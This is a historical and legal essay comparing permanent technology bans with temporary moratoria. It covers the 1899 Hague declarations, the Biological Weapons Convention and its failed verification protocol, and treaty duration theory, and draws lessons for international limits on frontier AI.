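# Permanent Technology Bans and Temporary Moratoria: Which Held, Why, and What Carries Over to Frontier AI

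## Permanent bans, temporary moratoria and what it means for one to hold

Governments, scientists and research funders have restricted technologies for well over a century, sometimes permanently and sometimes temporarily. States banned biological weapons and blinding lasers with no end date. In 1899 the states meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. In the 1970s molecular biologists paused some work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, while they worked out safety rules. These restrictions differ in scope, in legal force and in who agreed to them. They also differ in whether they continue or lapse if nobody acts, which matters most for how they end.

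A permanent ban continues until someone acts to end it or withdraws from it. A fixed-term moratorium lapses on a set date unless its supporters renew it. A conditional moratorium lasts until some body finds that its stated ending condition, such as the adoption of safety rules, has been satisfied. If the body never meets or never agrees, the moratorium continues and can become a permanent ban in practice.

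Because of this default, opponents of a permanent ban must gather the support to lift it, while supporters of a fixed-term moratorium must gather the support to extend it. In a forum that works by consensus, a single objector can block the repeal of a permanent ban or the extension of a fixed-term moratorium. A review clause, which requires the parties to re-examine a restriction at set times, does not change this, because the default still applies if the review ends in disagreement.

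Proposals to restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, now range from temporary caps on compute (the computation used to train or run a system) to a 2026 bill to ban superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that the mechanism for weakening or ending such limits has received little attention.

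### Duration and exit

A "permanent" ban continues by default, but treaties differ in whether and how easily a party may leave. The Biological Weapons Convention has unlimited duration, yet it lets a party withdraw with three months' notice. That is short for a treaty. Finke puts even four months at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements analysed by the political scientists Koremenos and Nau. The United Nations Charter, by contrast, has no terms for ending it.

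The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties begin, operate and end, sets the background rules. Under Article 54, a treaty may end, or a party may leave it, either as the treaty itself provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Even a permanent treaty ban can therefore be reversed if all its parties agree.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on ending or leaving it, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A party that has such a right must give at least twelve months' notice. Negotiators who want a ban that is hard to leave could therefore omit the withdrawal clause, but they seldom do. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes withdrawal clauses as pervasive. These clauses often depart from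 the twelve-month default. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that more than half the agreements in the main data set on the subject set a different notice period.

A state with no right to withdraw may still try to invoke Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. The drafters worded it as a prohibition with a narrow exception. A state may not rely on such a change unless the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A state also may not invoke the article if its own breach caused the change. Huysmans and Crombez note that legal scholars disagree about whether the doctrine works in practice.

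Technology restrictions look like a poor fit for a test that requires an unforeseen change. States usually restrict a technology because they expect it to advance, so it is hard to call that advance unforeseen. Finke finds it hard to predict what would meet the test for an agreement limiting AI, but suggests that one likely scenario is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the states inside it. Negotiators would almost certainly have discussed that danger beforehand.

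Under Article 60, a material breach by one party to a treaty among many states also lets the others suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement. Any one of them may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", as a breach of an arms control treaty can, since one state's cheating can endanger all the others. Under Article 43, however, a state that withdraws must still honour any duty that binds it under international law independently of the treaty.

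None of these articles governs a pause that scientists declare among themselves or that a funding agency imposes on its grants. That gap matters especially for conditional moratoria. Finke surveyed eight arms and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Anyone drafting an ending condition for a treaty has few models in treaty law and must look to science policy instead.

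### Why states choose an end date

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has argued for two decades that an end date often makes a state's promise more credible. Scholars of international relations have tended to assume that a state makes its promises credible by binding itself, which would make an end date look like a sign of weakness.

In the model she set out in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states sign an agreement without knowing how it will divide the benefits, and they find out by living under it. If the term is unlimited, a state that does badly is stuck with that division and has reason to cheat or quit. A state that foresees this may refuse to sign. An end date followed by renegotiation limits the possible loss and lets the parties rewrite the terms using what they have learned. The more uncertain states are about how the benefits will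 be divided, the more they should want an end date.

Noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, has the opposite effect. If the parties cannot tell whether a bad year came from the agreement or from bad luck, they learn little, and renegotiating is less useful. A later version of the theory, in Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), added that states use end dates more when they are averse to risk and less when end dates are burdensome.

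Coffee is the clearest example in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019). The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Koremenos argues that the fight over shares would have been intractable without an end date, which let every state accept the quotas for a few years and then bargain again. The parties changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of the total quota fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one.

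*(Re)discovering the continent* goes further and treats a finite term as necessary for any agreement under high uncertainty, using the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its case study. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed with the states without nuclear weapons about how long the treaty should last, and the superpowers made concessions. States were still negotiating its duration six years after the talks began.

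The theory applies only partly to technology bans. Coffee exporters learned from each year's trade under the agreement, but states that stop developing a technology lose the most direct way of learning what it would have done and whom it would have affected. They can still learn from neighbouring research, simulations or whatever work the restriction permits, so the case for setting an end date is stronger when a halt allows safety research than when it stops everything.

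Koremenos tested her ideas on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the register of treaties that states file with the UN. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders judged what problem each agreement had to solve, including how uncertain its consequences were. A separate set recorded each agreement's provisions, so that no coder's view of the problem could influence how they read the duration clause. About 60% of the agreements faced high uncertainty about their consequences, and the statistical tests strongly supported the link between uncertainty and finite durations.

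In the sample of treaties Koremenos studies in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the typical agreement has an end date. Just over half of the environmental agreements have one, as do more than 80% of the economic ones. According to the book's chapter on *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, 70% of the sample have withdrawal clauses and 19% have escape clauses, which temporarily excuse a party from some duty while it remains in the agreement. Only 13 agreements, around 6%, have no end date, withdrawal clause or escape clause, so a permanent ban with no exit would be rare among treaties.

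It is less clear how far this applies to technology bans. Much of the data covers economic agreements. Koremenos's 2009 working paper describes an earlier version with 145 agreements, of which 71 were economic and 25 concerned security. The sample also includes only agreements that came into force, so it cannot show how many negotiations failed because the proposed agreement had no end date.

*Design in Context* (2014) raised a different objection. It reanalysed her 2005 data and added a variable she had left out, whether the partners already had agreements with one another. Those that did were more likely to set time limits and less likely to include exit clauses, and the effect of uncertainty also varied with this history. A short term may therefore come partly from familiarity, since partners who have dealt with each other before can expect to do so again. Rivals negotiating their first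 restriction on a new technology have no such history.

Agreements with end dates also seem to take less time to negotiate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats every agreement as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. If the parties expect to deal with each other far into the future, enforcement becomes easier because a cheat has more to lose, but bargaining becomes harder because a bad deal will hurt for longer. Consistent with this, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as finite and other short-term ones. When a technology is moving fast, a slow negotiation may finish after the development it was meant to prevent has already happened.

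The drawback of a deadline is that people prepare for it. Finke warns that AI developers who feel sure a limit will lapse could spend its last months getting ready to speed up, and that the parties might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would be harder to enforce. Lobbyists can also time their campaigns to the expiry date. By Fearon's logic, the threat of losing future cooperation also weakens as the end of cooperation approaches.

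This is a serious objection, but its force depends on what the parties expect to follow. The coffee producers expected another agreement, and a producer that cheated in the final year would have entered the next negotiations with a reputation for cheating. Preparing for the day after expiry is most advantageous when everyone believes there will be no further agreement. Replacing the date with a condition does not remove the problem. Companies with money at stake will work to satisfy the condition whether or not the danger that prompted it has passed, and opponents of the technology may work just as hard to keep it unmet.

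### Telling whether a restriction held

A restriction holds if those it covers comply with it and, if it ends, it ends as its designers intended. Judging any case, from the Hague declarations to genome editing, requires answering four questions.

One test of a restriction is whether the actors able to break it complied. Compliance by a hundred states that could never have built the weapon is weak evidence compared with the conduct of the three or four that could.

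It is usually hardest to establish whether anyone with a motive to break a ban or moratorium tested it, because an unbuilt technology leaves few traces of why nobody built it. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) collects dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, for reasons that include cost, infighting, law, public pressure and lack of interest. Inventors in England left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas worries more about the reverse mistake, in which observers conclude that a weapon could never have worked when a government in fact gave it up for fear of the risks. The best evidence that a restriction held is a party that had the means and a reason to go ahead, but stopped.

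How long a ban or moratorium lasted should be judged relative to the speed of the technology as well as in calendar time. A six-month pause that everyone respected held for its full term, but it is weak evidence about whether the same people would have respected a ten-year pause.

One test of whether a ban or moratorium held is whether it ended as designed or through breach or withdrawal. A ban that loses a major party through withdrawal has failed to hold for that party, even if the state gave proper notice under a withdrawal clause and so broke no law. Counting lawful withdrawal as failure is debatable, but negotiators include these clauses as insurance against events they hope to avoid.

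A moratorium has held if its makers lift it on its own terms. Koremenos defended a similar point against the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had measured the durability of American agreements by how long they stayed on the government's list of treaties in force, and so counted any that dropped off as failures. She compared a finite agreement to treatment for a broken limb, which nobody says has failed when the hospital visits stop because the bone has healed. The coffee agreements ended after prices had steadied and the Latin American economies had diversified. Similarly, researchers who pause until they have safety rules, adopt the rules and then resume work have kept their moratorium. So have states that obey a five-year ban for five years and let it lapse. If these cases counted as failures, every temporary restriction would fail by definition, and any comparison would favor permanent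 bans from the start.

A restriction can hold without succeeding, because holding requires only that the people bound by it comply while it is in force. A fixed-term moratorium can run its full course and expire with the danger unchanged, and a committee can declare an ending condition met because its members are tired of waiting. In both cases the restriction held, and the fault lies with those who chose the date or judged the condition.

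## The Hague declarations of 1899: a five-year ban beside two permanent ones

In May 1899 delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague, at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, to discuss limits on armaments. Russia wanted to freeze military budgets and stop the introduction of new guns, muskets and explosives. The other powers rejected nearly all of this, but they agreed to three declarations, which banned launching projectiles and explosives from balloons, firing shells that spread asphyxiating gas, and using bullets that expand in the body. The balloon ban ran for five years, and the other two had no end date.

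The same states drafted all three declarations in the same ten weeks. The International Committee of the Red Cross's texts of *Declaration (IV,1)*, on balloons, and *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* are nearly identical apart from the sentence that states the ban. Both let a party leave on a year's notice. The five-year limit on the balloon ban is therefore the main legal difference between them, and few historical cases allow a cleaner comparison of temporary and permanent bans. But there are only three declarations, and the weapons had little in common.

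### Why only the balloon ban had an end date

A subcommission first voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban, after General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands likened attacks from the air, which troops could not guard against, to treachery. A week later Captain William Crozier, the American army delegate, moved to cut the ban to five years, though he had voted for the permanent one.

*The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (Hull, 1908) reprints Crozier's speech. Crozier thought it right to forbid the use of balloons for now because those of 1899 could not be steered and dropped small loads on soldiers and civilians alike. But he said a perfected balloon might strike the decisive point of a battle, end it sooner and spare everyone who was not at that spot. Since nobody could yet tell whether it would, he urged, "Let us confine our action within the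 limits of our knowledge." France and Britain supported the motion, a Russian attempt to get a ten-year ban failed, and the vote for five years was unanimous. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900), by another American delegate, explains that the time limit preserved "liberty of action" in case invention changed the circumstances.

This is close to Koremenos's theory that states unsure of an agreement's consequences prefer an end date. But the delegates set no end date for the ban on gas shells, though they knew even less about these weapons, which no army had in practical use. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, told the conference that it would be voting on gas in ignorance, and that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. He also saw no logic in sparing men from gas when torpedoes could drown hundreds of sailors. These were largely Crozier's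 arguments, but Mahan drew a different conclusion and voted against the ban outright. Balloons had gone to the military subcommission and gas to the naval one, so the bans may have differed in duration partly because Crozier sat on the first and Mahan on the second.

### The clause that released everyone

All three declarations applied only in a war between parties, and they stopped applying once a state outside the agreement joined either side. This condition, known as a general participation clause, meant that no state had to obey a ban while one of its enemies was free to ignore it. It also meant that a single outside state, however small, could release every belligerent from the bans by joining the war.

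The clause also left colonial wars outside the bans, which some delegates saw as an advantage. Holls describes a private meeting in which the Dutch delegate van Karnebeek responded to Britain's objection to the bullet ban. Van Karnebeek pointed out that a rule binding only its parties would not restrict British troops in what he called "savage warfare".

The clause mattered less in the First World War than one might expect. Britain had stayed out of the gas and bullet declarations in 1899 but joined both on 30 August 1907 (UK government, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907). By 1915 all the main belligerents were parties to the gas ban, so the clause did not release Germany from it. The United States never joined either declaration, so on a plain reading of the clause, its entry into the war in April 1917 ended the legal force of both for the rest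 of the war. By then, both sides had been using gas for well over a year.

### Balloons: a ban that lapsed and a renewal that never ended

The declaration did not state when its five years began. Hull says it expired in July 1904, five years after the signing. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* gives the expiry date as 4 September 1905, five years after the first ratifications. By Hull's date, the ban had lapsed before China ratified it in November 1904.

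Going by the later date, the term covered almost all of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Russia and Japan were both parties, and neither bombed the other from the air. The ban held, but this is weak evidence of restraint, because the balloons of the time were as useless for bombing as Crozier had said.

By the time the second Hague conference met in 1907, that had changed. Delegates heard reports of a German airship flying at thirty miles an hour, and of the French prime minister and war minister spending two hours over Paris in the steerable *La Patrie*. Belgium proposed renewing the ban for five years, and Britain had the term changed to run until the end of a third peace conference. The renewal passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, but Germany, France and Russia voted against it. Russia had asked for a longer ban in 1899. Japan abstained, explaining that it saw little use in binding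 itself toward some powers while it had to keep up with the others.

The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the 1907 *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* shows that few major powers joined, despite its majority support. Britain and the United States ratified it. Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan never signed, and Austria-Hungary and Turkey signed without ratifying. Italy therefore broke no promise when its airmen dropped the first bombs from aeroplanes, on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911. When Britain went to war alongside France and against Germany in 1914, the participation clause meant that the renewal did not bind Britain either.

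The 1907 declaration renewed the ban until the close of a third conference, which never met. The commentary in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* notes that the declaration therefore remains formally in force. In theory, it still forbids Britain and the United States from bombing each other. The renewal was in effect a conditional moratorium, but on paper it has become a permanent ban.

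The 1907 attempt to get a permanent ban also led the conference to change the rules on land warfare. These already prohibited attacks on undefended towns, and the conference added the words "by whatever means" to cover attacks from the air. That rule failed too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a review of past attempts to restrict weapons, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that rules that allow a weapon against some targets but not others tend to collapse in wartime, and that the Hague delegates did not foresee how futile defence against air attack would be.

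### Gas: a permanent ban that broke

On 22 April 1915 German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front near Ypres in Belgium. Germany had ratified the gas declaration in 1900. Germany's defenders made several legal arguments, which the legal historian Miloš Vec and others examine in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017).

Two of these arguments relied on the declaration's wording. The parties had promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". A gas cylinder fixed in a trench is not a projectile, and a shell that also scatters metal fragments has more than one object. The drafters had narrowed the ban to a "sole object" because an Austro-Hungarian delegate objected that all explosives give off some harmful gas, and they wanted to avoid outlawing ordinary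 shells.

The cylinder argument is hard to fault as a reading of the declaration. But the same conference also adopted rules for land warfare that forbade "poison or poisoned arms", without specifying how an army delivered the poison. Some lawyers answered that this older rule concerned wells, food and blades. Most commentators before 1915 had discussed it in those terms, and few had considered gas.

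Germany also called the attack a reprisal for French use of gas. France had used a non-lethal irritant in August 1914, but modern historians reject the reprisal claim. Pleading reprisal also meant accepting that the rule applied, because a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that answers an enemy's unlawful act. Others appealed to military necessity, which on one German view could override the laws of war altogether. Fritz Haber, the chemist who ran the gas programme, testified in 1923 that the chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, had apparently reviewed the legal question himself and had no doubts.

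The legal response to the attack was weak. The British commander, Sir John French, denounced it in a battle report as contrary to the Hague agreement, but Vec found hardly any official protest from other governments. The Red Cross did not appeal to all the belligerents to stop using gas until February 1918. The Allies, who had used it since the autumn of 1915, replied that they were acting in reprisal.

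The military motive for using gas was strong. According to NDU Press (2020), both sides reasoned that whoever broke the stalemate in the trenches would win, and gas seemed likely to break it by killing more of the enemy. Falkenhayn also wanted a weapon that would not overburden German industry. Gas did not break the stalemate, but the commanders did not know that when they had to decide in 1915.

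After the war the Treaty of Versailles repeated the ban, and on 17 June 1925 states signed the Geneva Protocol. It prohibits the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous "or other gases", whatever the method of delivery, and of bacteriological weapons. It dropped the 1899 declaration's references to projectiles and their sole object, which closed both wartime loopholes. The negotiators could not agree on controls over production. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* attributes this to dual use, since toxic chemicals also have peaceful purposes. Maskell (2026), in *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban*, notes that development and production remained legal. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that the protocol would cease to bind them if an enemy violated it, which made it close to a mutual promise not to use gas first, backed by stockpiles.

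That promise held best between enemies who could both retaliate. Ethiopia joined the 1899 gas declaration in August 1935, two months before Italy invaded. Italy was a party to both the declaration and the protocol, but its aircraft still attacked Ethiopian troops with mustard gas. In the Second World War, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, Germany killed with poison gas on a vast scale but never used it against a power that could retaliate with gas. Military advice was also a restraint. In 1944, when Churchill seemed keen to use gas against Germany, the British chiefs of staff argued against it. States banned the possession of chemical weapons in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, two decades after they banned the possession of biological weapons.

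### Bullets: a permanent ban that mostly held

The third declaration targeted a weapon already in service, the British Dum-Dum bullet. The British made it at an arsenal near Calcutta and left its lead tip bare so that it would spread on impact. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, defended it by describing a man in one of Britain's Indian wars who was shot with five ordinary bullets and still walked to a hospital. The committee nonetheless voted 20 to 2 to forbid bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those with an incomplete or cut jacket. Britain and the United States voted against, and Portugal abstained.

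Crozier thought this wording was a mistake because it described only one kind of construction, leaving designers free to build something worse, such as a bullet that tumbled inside the body. The American alternative, which the committee never voted on, would have banned any bullet that inflicted wounds beyond what was needed to put a soldier out of action.

Crozier was partly right, because some modern rifle bullets tumble or break up in the body and the declaration does not mention them. But the rule has lasted. In *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, Coupland and Loye (2003) found many adherents and, despite allegations, no proven violation that they knew of. They describe the ban as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes using expanding bullets a war crime. Finabel (2026) still treats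 the 1899 declaration as one of two treaties that specifically regulate bullets, along with the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets.

Police forces, however, regularly use expanding bullets, as do civilians for self-defence. The United States has never joined the declaration, and its military's law of war manual treats expanding bullets as lawful unless they are designed to cause unnecessary suffering.

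### Duration, military value and wording

The gas and bullet bans both had no end date, so duration cannot explain why the gas ban broke within fifteen years while the bullet ban has lasted for more than a century. Military value explains more. Full-jacketed bullets were good enough for wars between modern armies, so those armies lost little by giving up expanding ones. In 1915, gas looked like a way to break the stalemate in the trenches. Aircraft were more valuable than either, and the powers that were building them refused to renew the five-year ban on aerial bombing.

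The wording also mattered, but less. The balloon ban was the best drafted of the three for a changing technology, because it also covered "other new methods of a similar nature" and so applied to aeroplanes four years before the Wright brothers flew, but it still failed. The gas ban's narrow wording gave Germany an excuse, but Italy's attacks on Ethiopia suggest that a tighter text would not have stopped a state that wanted to use gas and did not fear retaliation. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that detailed technical rules work better for existing weapons than for future ones. That fits the bullet ban, whose drafters could describe an existing cartridge. It also fits the gas ban, whose drafters had to imagine a gas shell, because the first major gas attack used cylinders instead.

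The five-year term also mattered, apart from military value and wording, because it let France and Germany leave the balloon ban without doing anything. Under a permanent ban, they would have had to give a year's notice that they wanted to be free to bomb from the air. That requirement may deter states more than it appears to, since the Dutch records for the gas and bullet declarations show that no state has ever formally renounced either one. But a permanent ban would probably not have kept bombs out of the First World War, because Germany used gas without ever renouncing the gas ban.

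## Biological weapons: a permanent ban without inspection

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germ weapons in war but let states make and store them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ran programmes. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which states began signing in April 1972, took effect in March 1975 and banned making and storing the weapons. It has no end date and no inspectors. Thousands of soldiers saw Germany use gas at Ypres in 1915, but the Soviet Union broke the BWC in closed laboratories, and Moscow did not admit it until 1992.

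### Why the United States gave up its weapons in 1969

The American programme began during the Second World War. The armed forces had tested its weapons but never used them in battle. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. The public was angry about tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and about a nerve agent test in Utah that had apparently killed thousands of sheep.

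The reviewers doubted that germ weapons were much use to a country with nuclear arms. Germs take days to sicken anyone, depend on the weather, and can spread back to the attacker's own side, so a commander could not plan a battle around them. Germ weapons also added little as a deterrent, because the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and President Richard Nixon told the speechwriter William Safire that it would. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were nearly alone in wanting to keep the option open.

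The other worry was that the weapons would spread to poorer states. Nuclear weapons cost too much for most countries to build. Biological weapons might offer a cheap way to kill on a similar scale, and American research was helping to show that they worked. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who made the case to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that a rich and powerful country had the most to lose from making mass killing cheap.

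On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating. In public he stressed their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and the risk of global epidemics. But the United States was giving up only the weapons it valued least. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and exempted herbicides and riot control agents, both then in use in Vietnam.

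In the same order, the United States backed the aims of a treaty that Britain had proposed that August. Britain wanted to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more and would be slower to give up. The Soviet Union insisted on treating the two together until March 1971, when it changed its position and offered its own draft. The two superpowers agreed on a text within months.

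The renunciation made a treaty easier to reach, but it also gave the United States less reason to hold out for inspections, since it had already decided to disarm whatever other states did. British officials thought it impossible to verify such a ban, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its soil. Britain's draft had provided for an investigation when a state alleged that another had used germ weapons. The final text replaced this with a weaker right to complain to the Security Council.

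### What the Convention requires

In Article I the parties promise never to develop, make, acquire or keep germs or toxins if the type or the amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. It applies "in any circumstances", so unlike the Hague declarations, it does not lapse if an enemy breaks it or stays outside the treaty.

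The words about peaceful purposes are the general-purpose criterion, which bans things by their intended purpose instead of by a list of items. The 1899 ban described gas shells and so did not cover gas cylinders. Because the 1972 convention names no specific germs, it also covers organisms that nobody could have made at the time. At the BWC Seventh Review Conference in 2011, the parties reaffirmed that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments and that using biological weapons violates it, which the article does not say outright.

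The drawback of this breadth is that a breach depends on intent. A laboratory may legally grow a dangerous organism to make a vaccine, but growing the same organism with the same equipment to make a weapon is illegal. The National Security Council memorandum already had this problem, because it limited the American programme to defence but allowed research into offensive aspects where necessary to work out what defences were needed. An outsider would struggle to tell such research from the start of a weapons programme. The criterion also does not cover dangerous experiments with peaceful aims, which is why funders later turned to pauses on pathogen research.

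Article II gave the parties nine months from the Convention's entry into force to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use. The heads of all American federal departments certified in January 1976 that they had complied. The year before, a Senate committee had examined how the Central Intelligence Agency came to keep a small stock of toxin that the president had ordered destroyed. Outsiders had little chance of finding a stock that a government meant to hide, since even a government that wanted to comply could overlook one of its own.

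A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The Council can order an investigation, but any of its five permanent members can veto it. Three of the five had run large offensive programmes, and one was about to expand its own.

Article XII provides for a conference to review how the Convention is working, taking new science into account. The treaty required only one, five years after entry into force, but the parties had held nine by 2022. They make decisions at these conferences by consensus.

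Article XIII gives the Convention unlimited duration. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the Convention's subject have put its supreme interests at risk, and it must explain those events to the other parties and to the Security Council. The BWC is one of the eight treaties in which Finke found no criteria for ending the agreement as a whole. This is hardly a flaw, since nobody wants biological weapons back. No party has ever used the withdrawal clause. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists 189 parties on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Israel has never signed, and Egypt has signed but not ratified.

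### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. In 1973, the year after it signed, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose civilian work on medicines concealed a weapons programme. The programme, which also involved military laboratories and other ministries, grew into the largest biological weapons effort in history and employed tens of thousands of people.

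Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said that Soviet scientists believed the Americans were cheating too. The belief was convenient but wrong. A treaty without inspection makes cheating easier to hide, and it also gives countries that comply no way to prove it, which was the position of the United States under the Convention.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and the United States raised the matter in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference in Geneva. The Soviet delegation repeated the meat explanation, and the conference had no way to check it.

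Some outside experts found the Soviet account plausible, including Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to disarm. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city to interview survivors and victims' families. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the suspected release and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The results, published in *Science* in 1994, ruled out contaminated meat as the cause. The team identified 66 deaths. Alibek later reported a colleague's figure of 105, and the true number remains uncertain, partly because the KGB had taken the hospital records.

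Defectors exposed the programme as a whole. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described its scale. The British and American governments confronted Moscow in private because they did not want to damage the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme, banned further work on it and said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia declared to the other parties that year that the offensive work had run from 1946 to March 1992, so by its own account it had been in breach for the Convention's first seventeen years.

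In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their biological sites to each other. Under this trilateral process, visitors would have unrestricted access to civilian sites, where they could take samples and interview staff, and visits to military sites would follow. Each side toured some of the other's civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but Russia would not open its military laboratories on terms the other two accepted. Russian officials complained that the visits treated their country as the only suspect, and the talks had died out by about 1996. Foreign inspectors have never examined Russia's main military biological laboratories, so nobody outside Russia can confirm that the programme ended when Yeltsin said it did.

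In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors helped expose a biological weapons programme. Iraq had signed the Convention in 1972 but not ratified it, and it built biological weapons in the 1980s. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made it ratify and sent inspectors with broad powers. For four years Iraq denied having an offensive programme. It admitted to one in July 1995, after inspectors showed that its purchases made no sense for civilian use, but admitted filling weapons with biological agents only after a senior official defected that August. The inspectors then destroyed its main production plant.

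Intrusive inspection can therefore work, but in Iraq it took years and required the country's defeat in war and some help from a defector. Without inspection, governments can also come to believe that a country has weapons it doesn't have. Inspectors were out of Iraq from the end of 1998 to late 2002, and the United States went to war in 2003 partly over biological weapons that American investigators later established Iraq no longer had.

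### Why the verification protocol collapsed in 2001

The revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq convinced many governments that the Convention needed a way to verify compliance. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories each year. A new organisation would visit some of these sites at random, ask about unclear declarations, and investigate when one party accused another of breaking the ban.

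On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no redrafting could save it. The first of three American objections was that the protocol would not catch cheats. Biological equipment is dual use and a weapons programme can be small, so a state could declare its civilian sites, pass every visit and do its illegal work elsewhere. Clean inspection reports might then give false confidence.

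Supporters such as Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratories, replied that the protocol did not have to catch everyone to be useful. They argued that declarations and visits would make a cover story harder to maintain, and that a state that lied in its declaration would be in breach without anyone having to prove what its germs were for. This argument fits the Soviet case well, because Biopreparat depended on enormous plants with a civilian cover, the kind of sites the protocol would have required Moscow to declare. It is less persuasive for a small programme, and the trilateral visits had already shown that a great power could block inspection by refusing access.

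The Americans also feared that visiting inspectors might learn the weak points in the country's defences against germ attack or steal valuable information from its drug companies, which led the world. But the protocol let the host country control what inspectors saw, largely because American negotiators had asked for such protections. The protocol's defenders had reason to feel aggrieved, since the United States had helped to weaken the inspections and then complained that they were too weak.

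The third objection concerned export controls, which mostly Western countries coordinate among themselves. Iran and several other states wanted the protocol to restrict these controls, and the United States feared losing a tool that directly slowed weapons programmes. The protocol's defenders answered that the compromise text did not oblige anyone to drop them. Still, the dispute is one reason to doubt that the protocol would have passed even with American support. China, Iran, Russia and others had objections too, but did not need to press them once the United States had taken the blame.

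Six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including one that built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials called the work defensive and legal. Critics pointed out that Article I bans delivery devices designed for hostile use and makes no exception for studying them. Visits and declarations might have revealed these projects, whether or not they were legal.

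In December 2001, on the last day of the fifth review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The other delegations were furious, and the conference adjourned for a year. Afterwards the parties met annually to exchange views but negotiated nothing binding. In 2006 they set up a support unit with three staff. They also ask each other for yearly reports on laboratories and outbreaks, but many states do not send them, and nobody checks the ones that are sent.

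### Allegations without a referee

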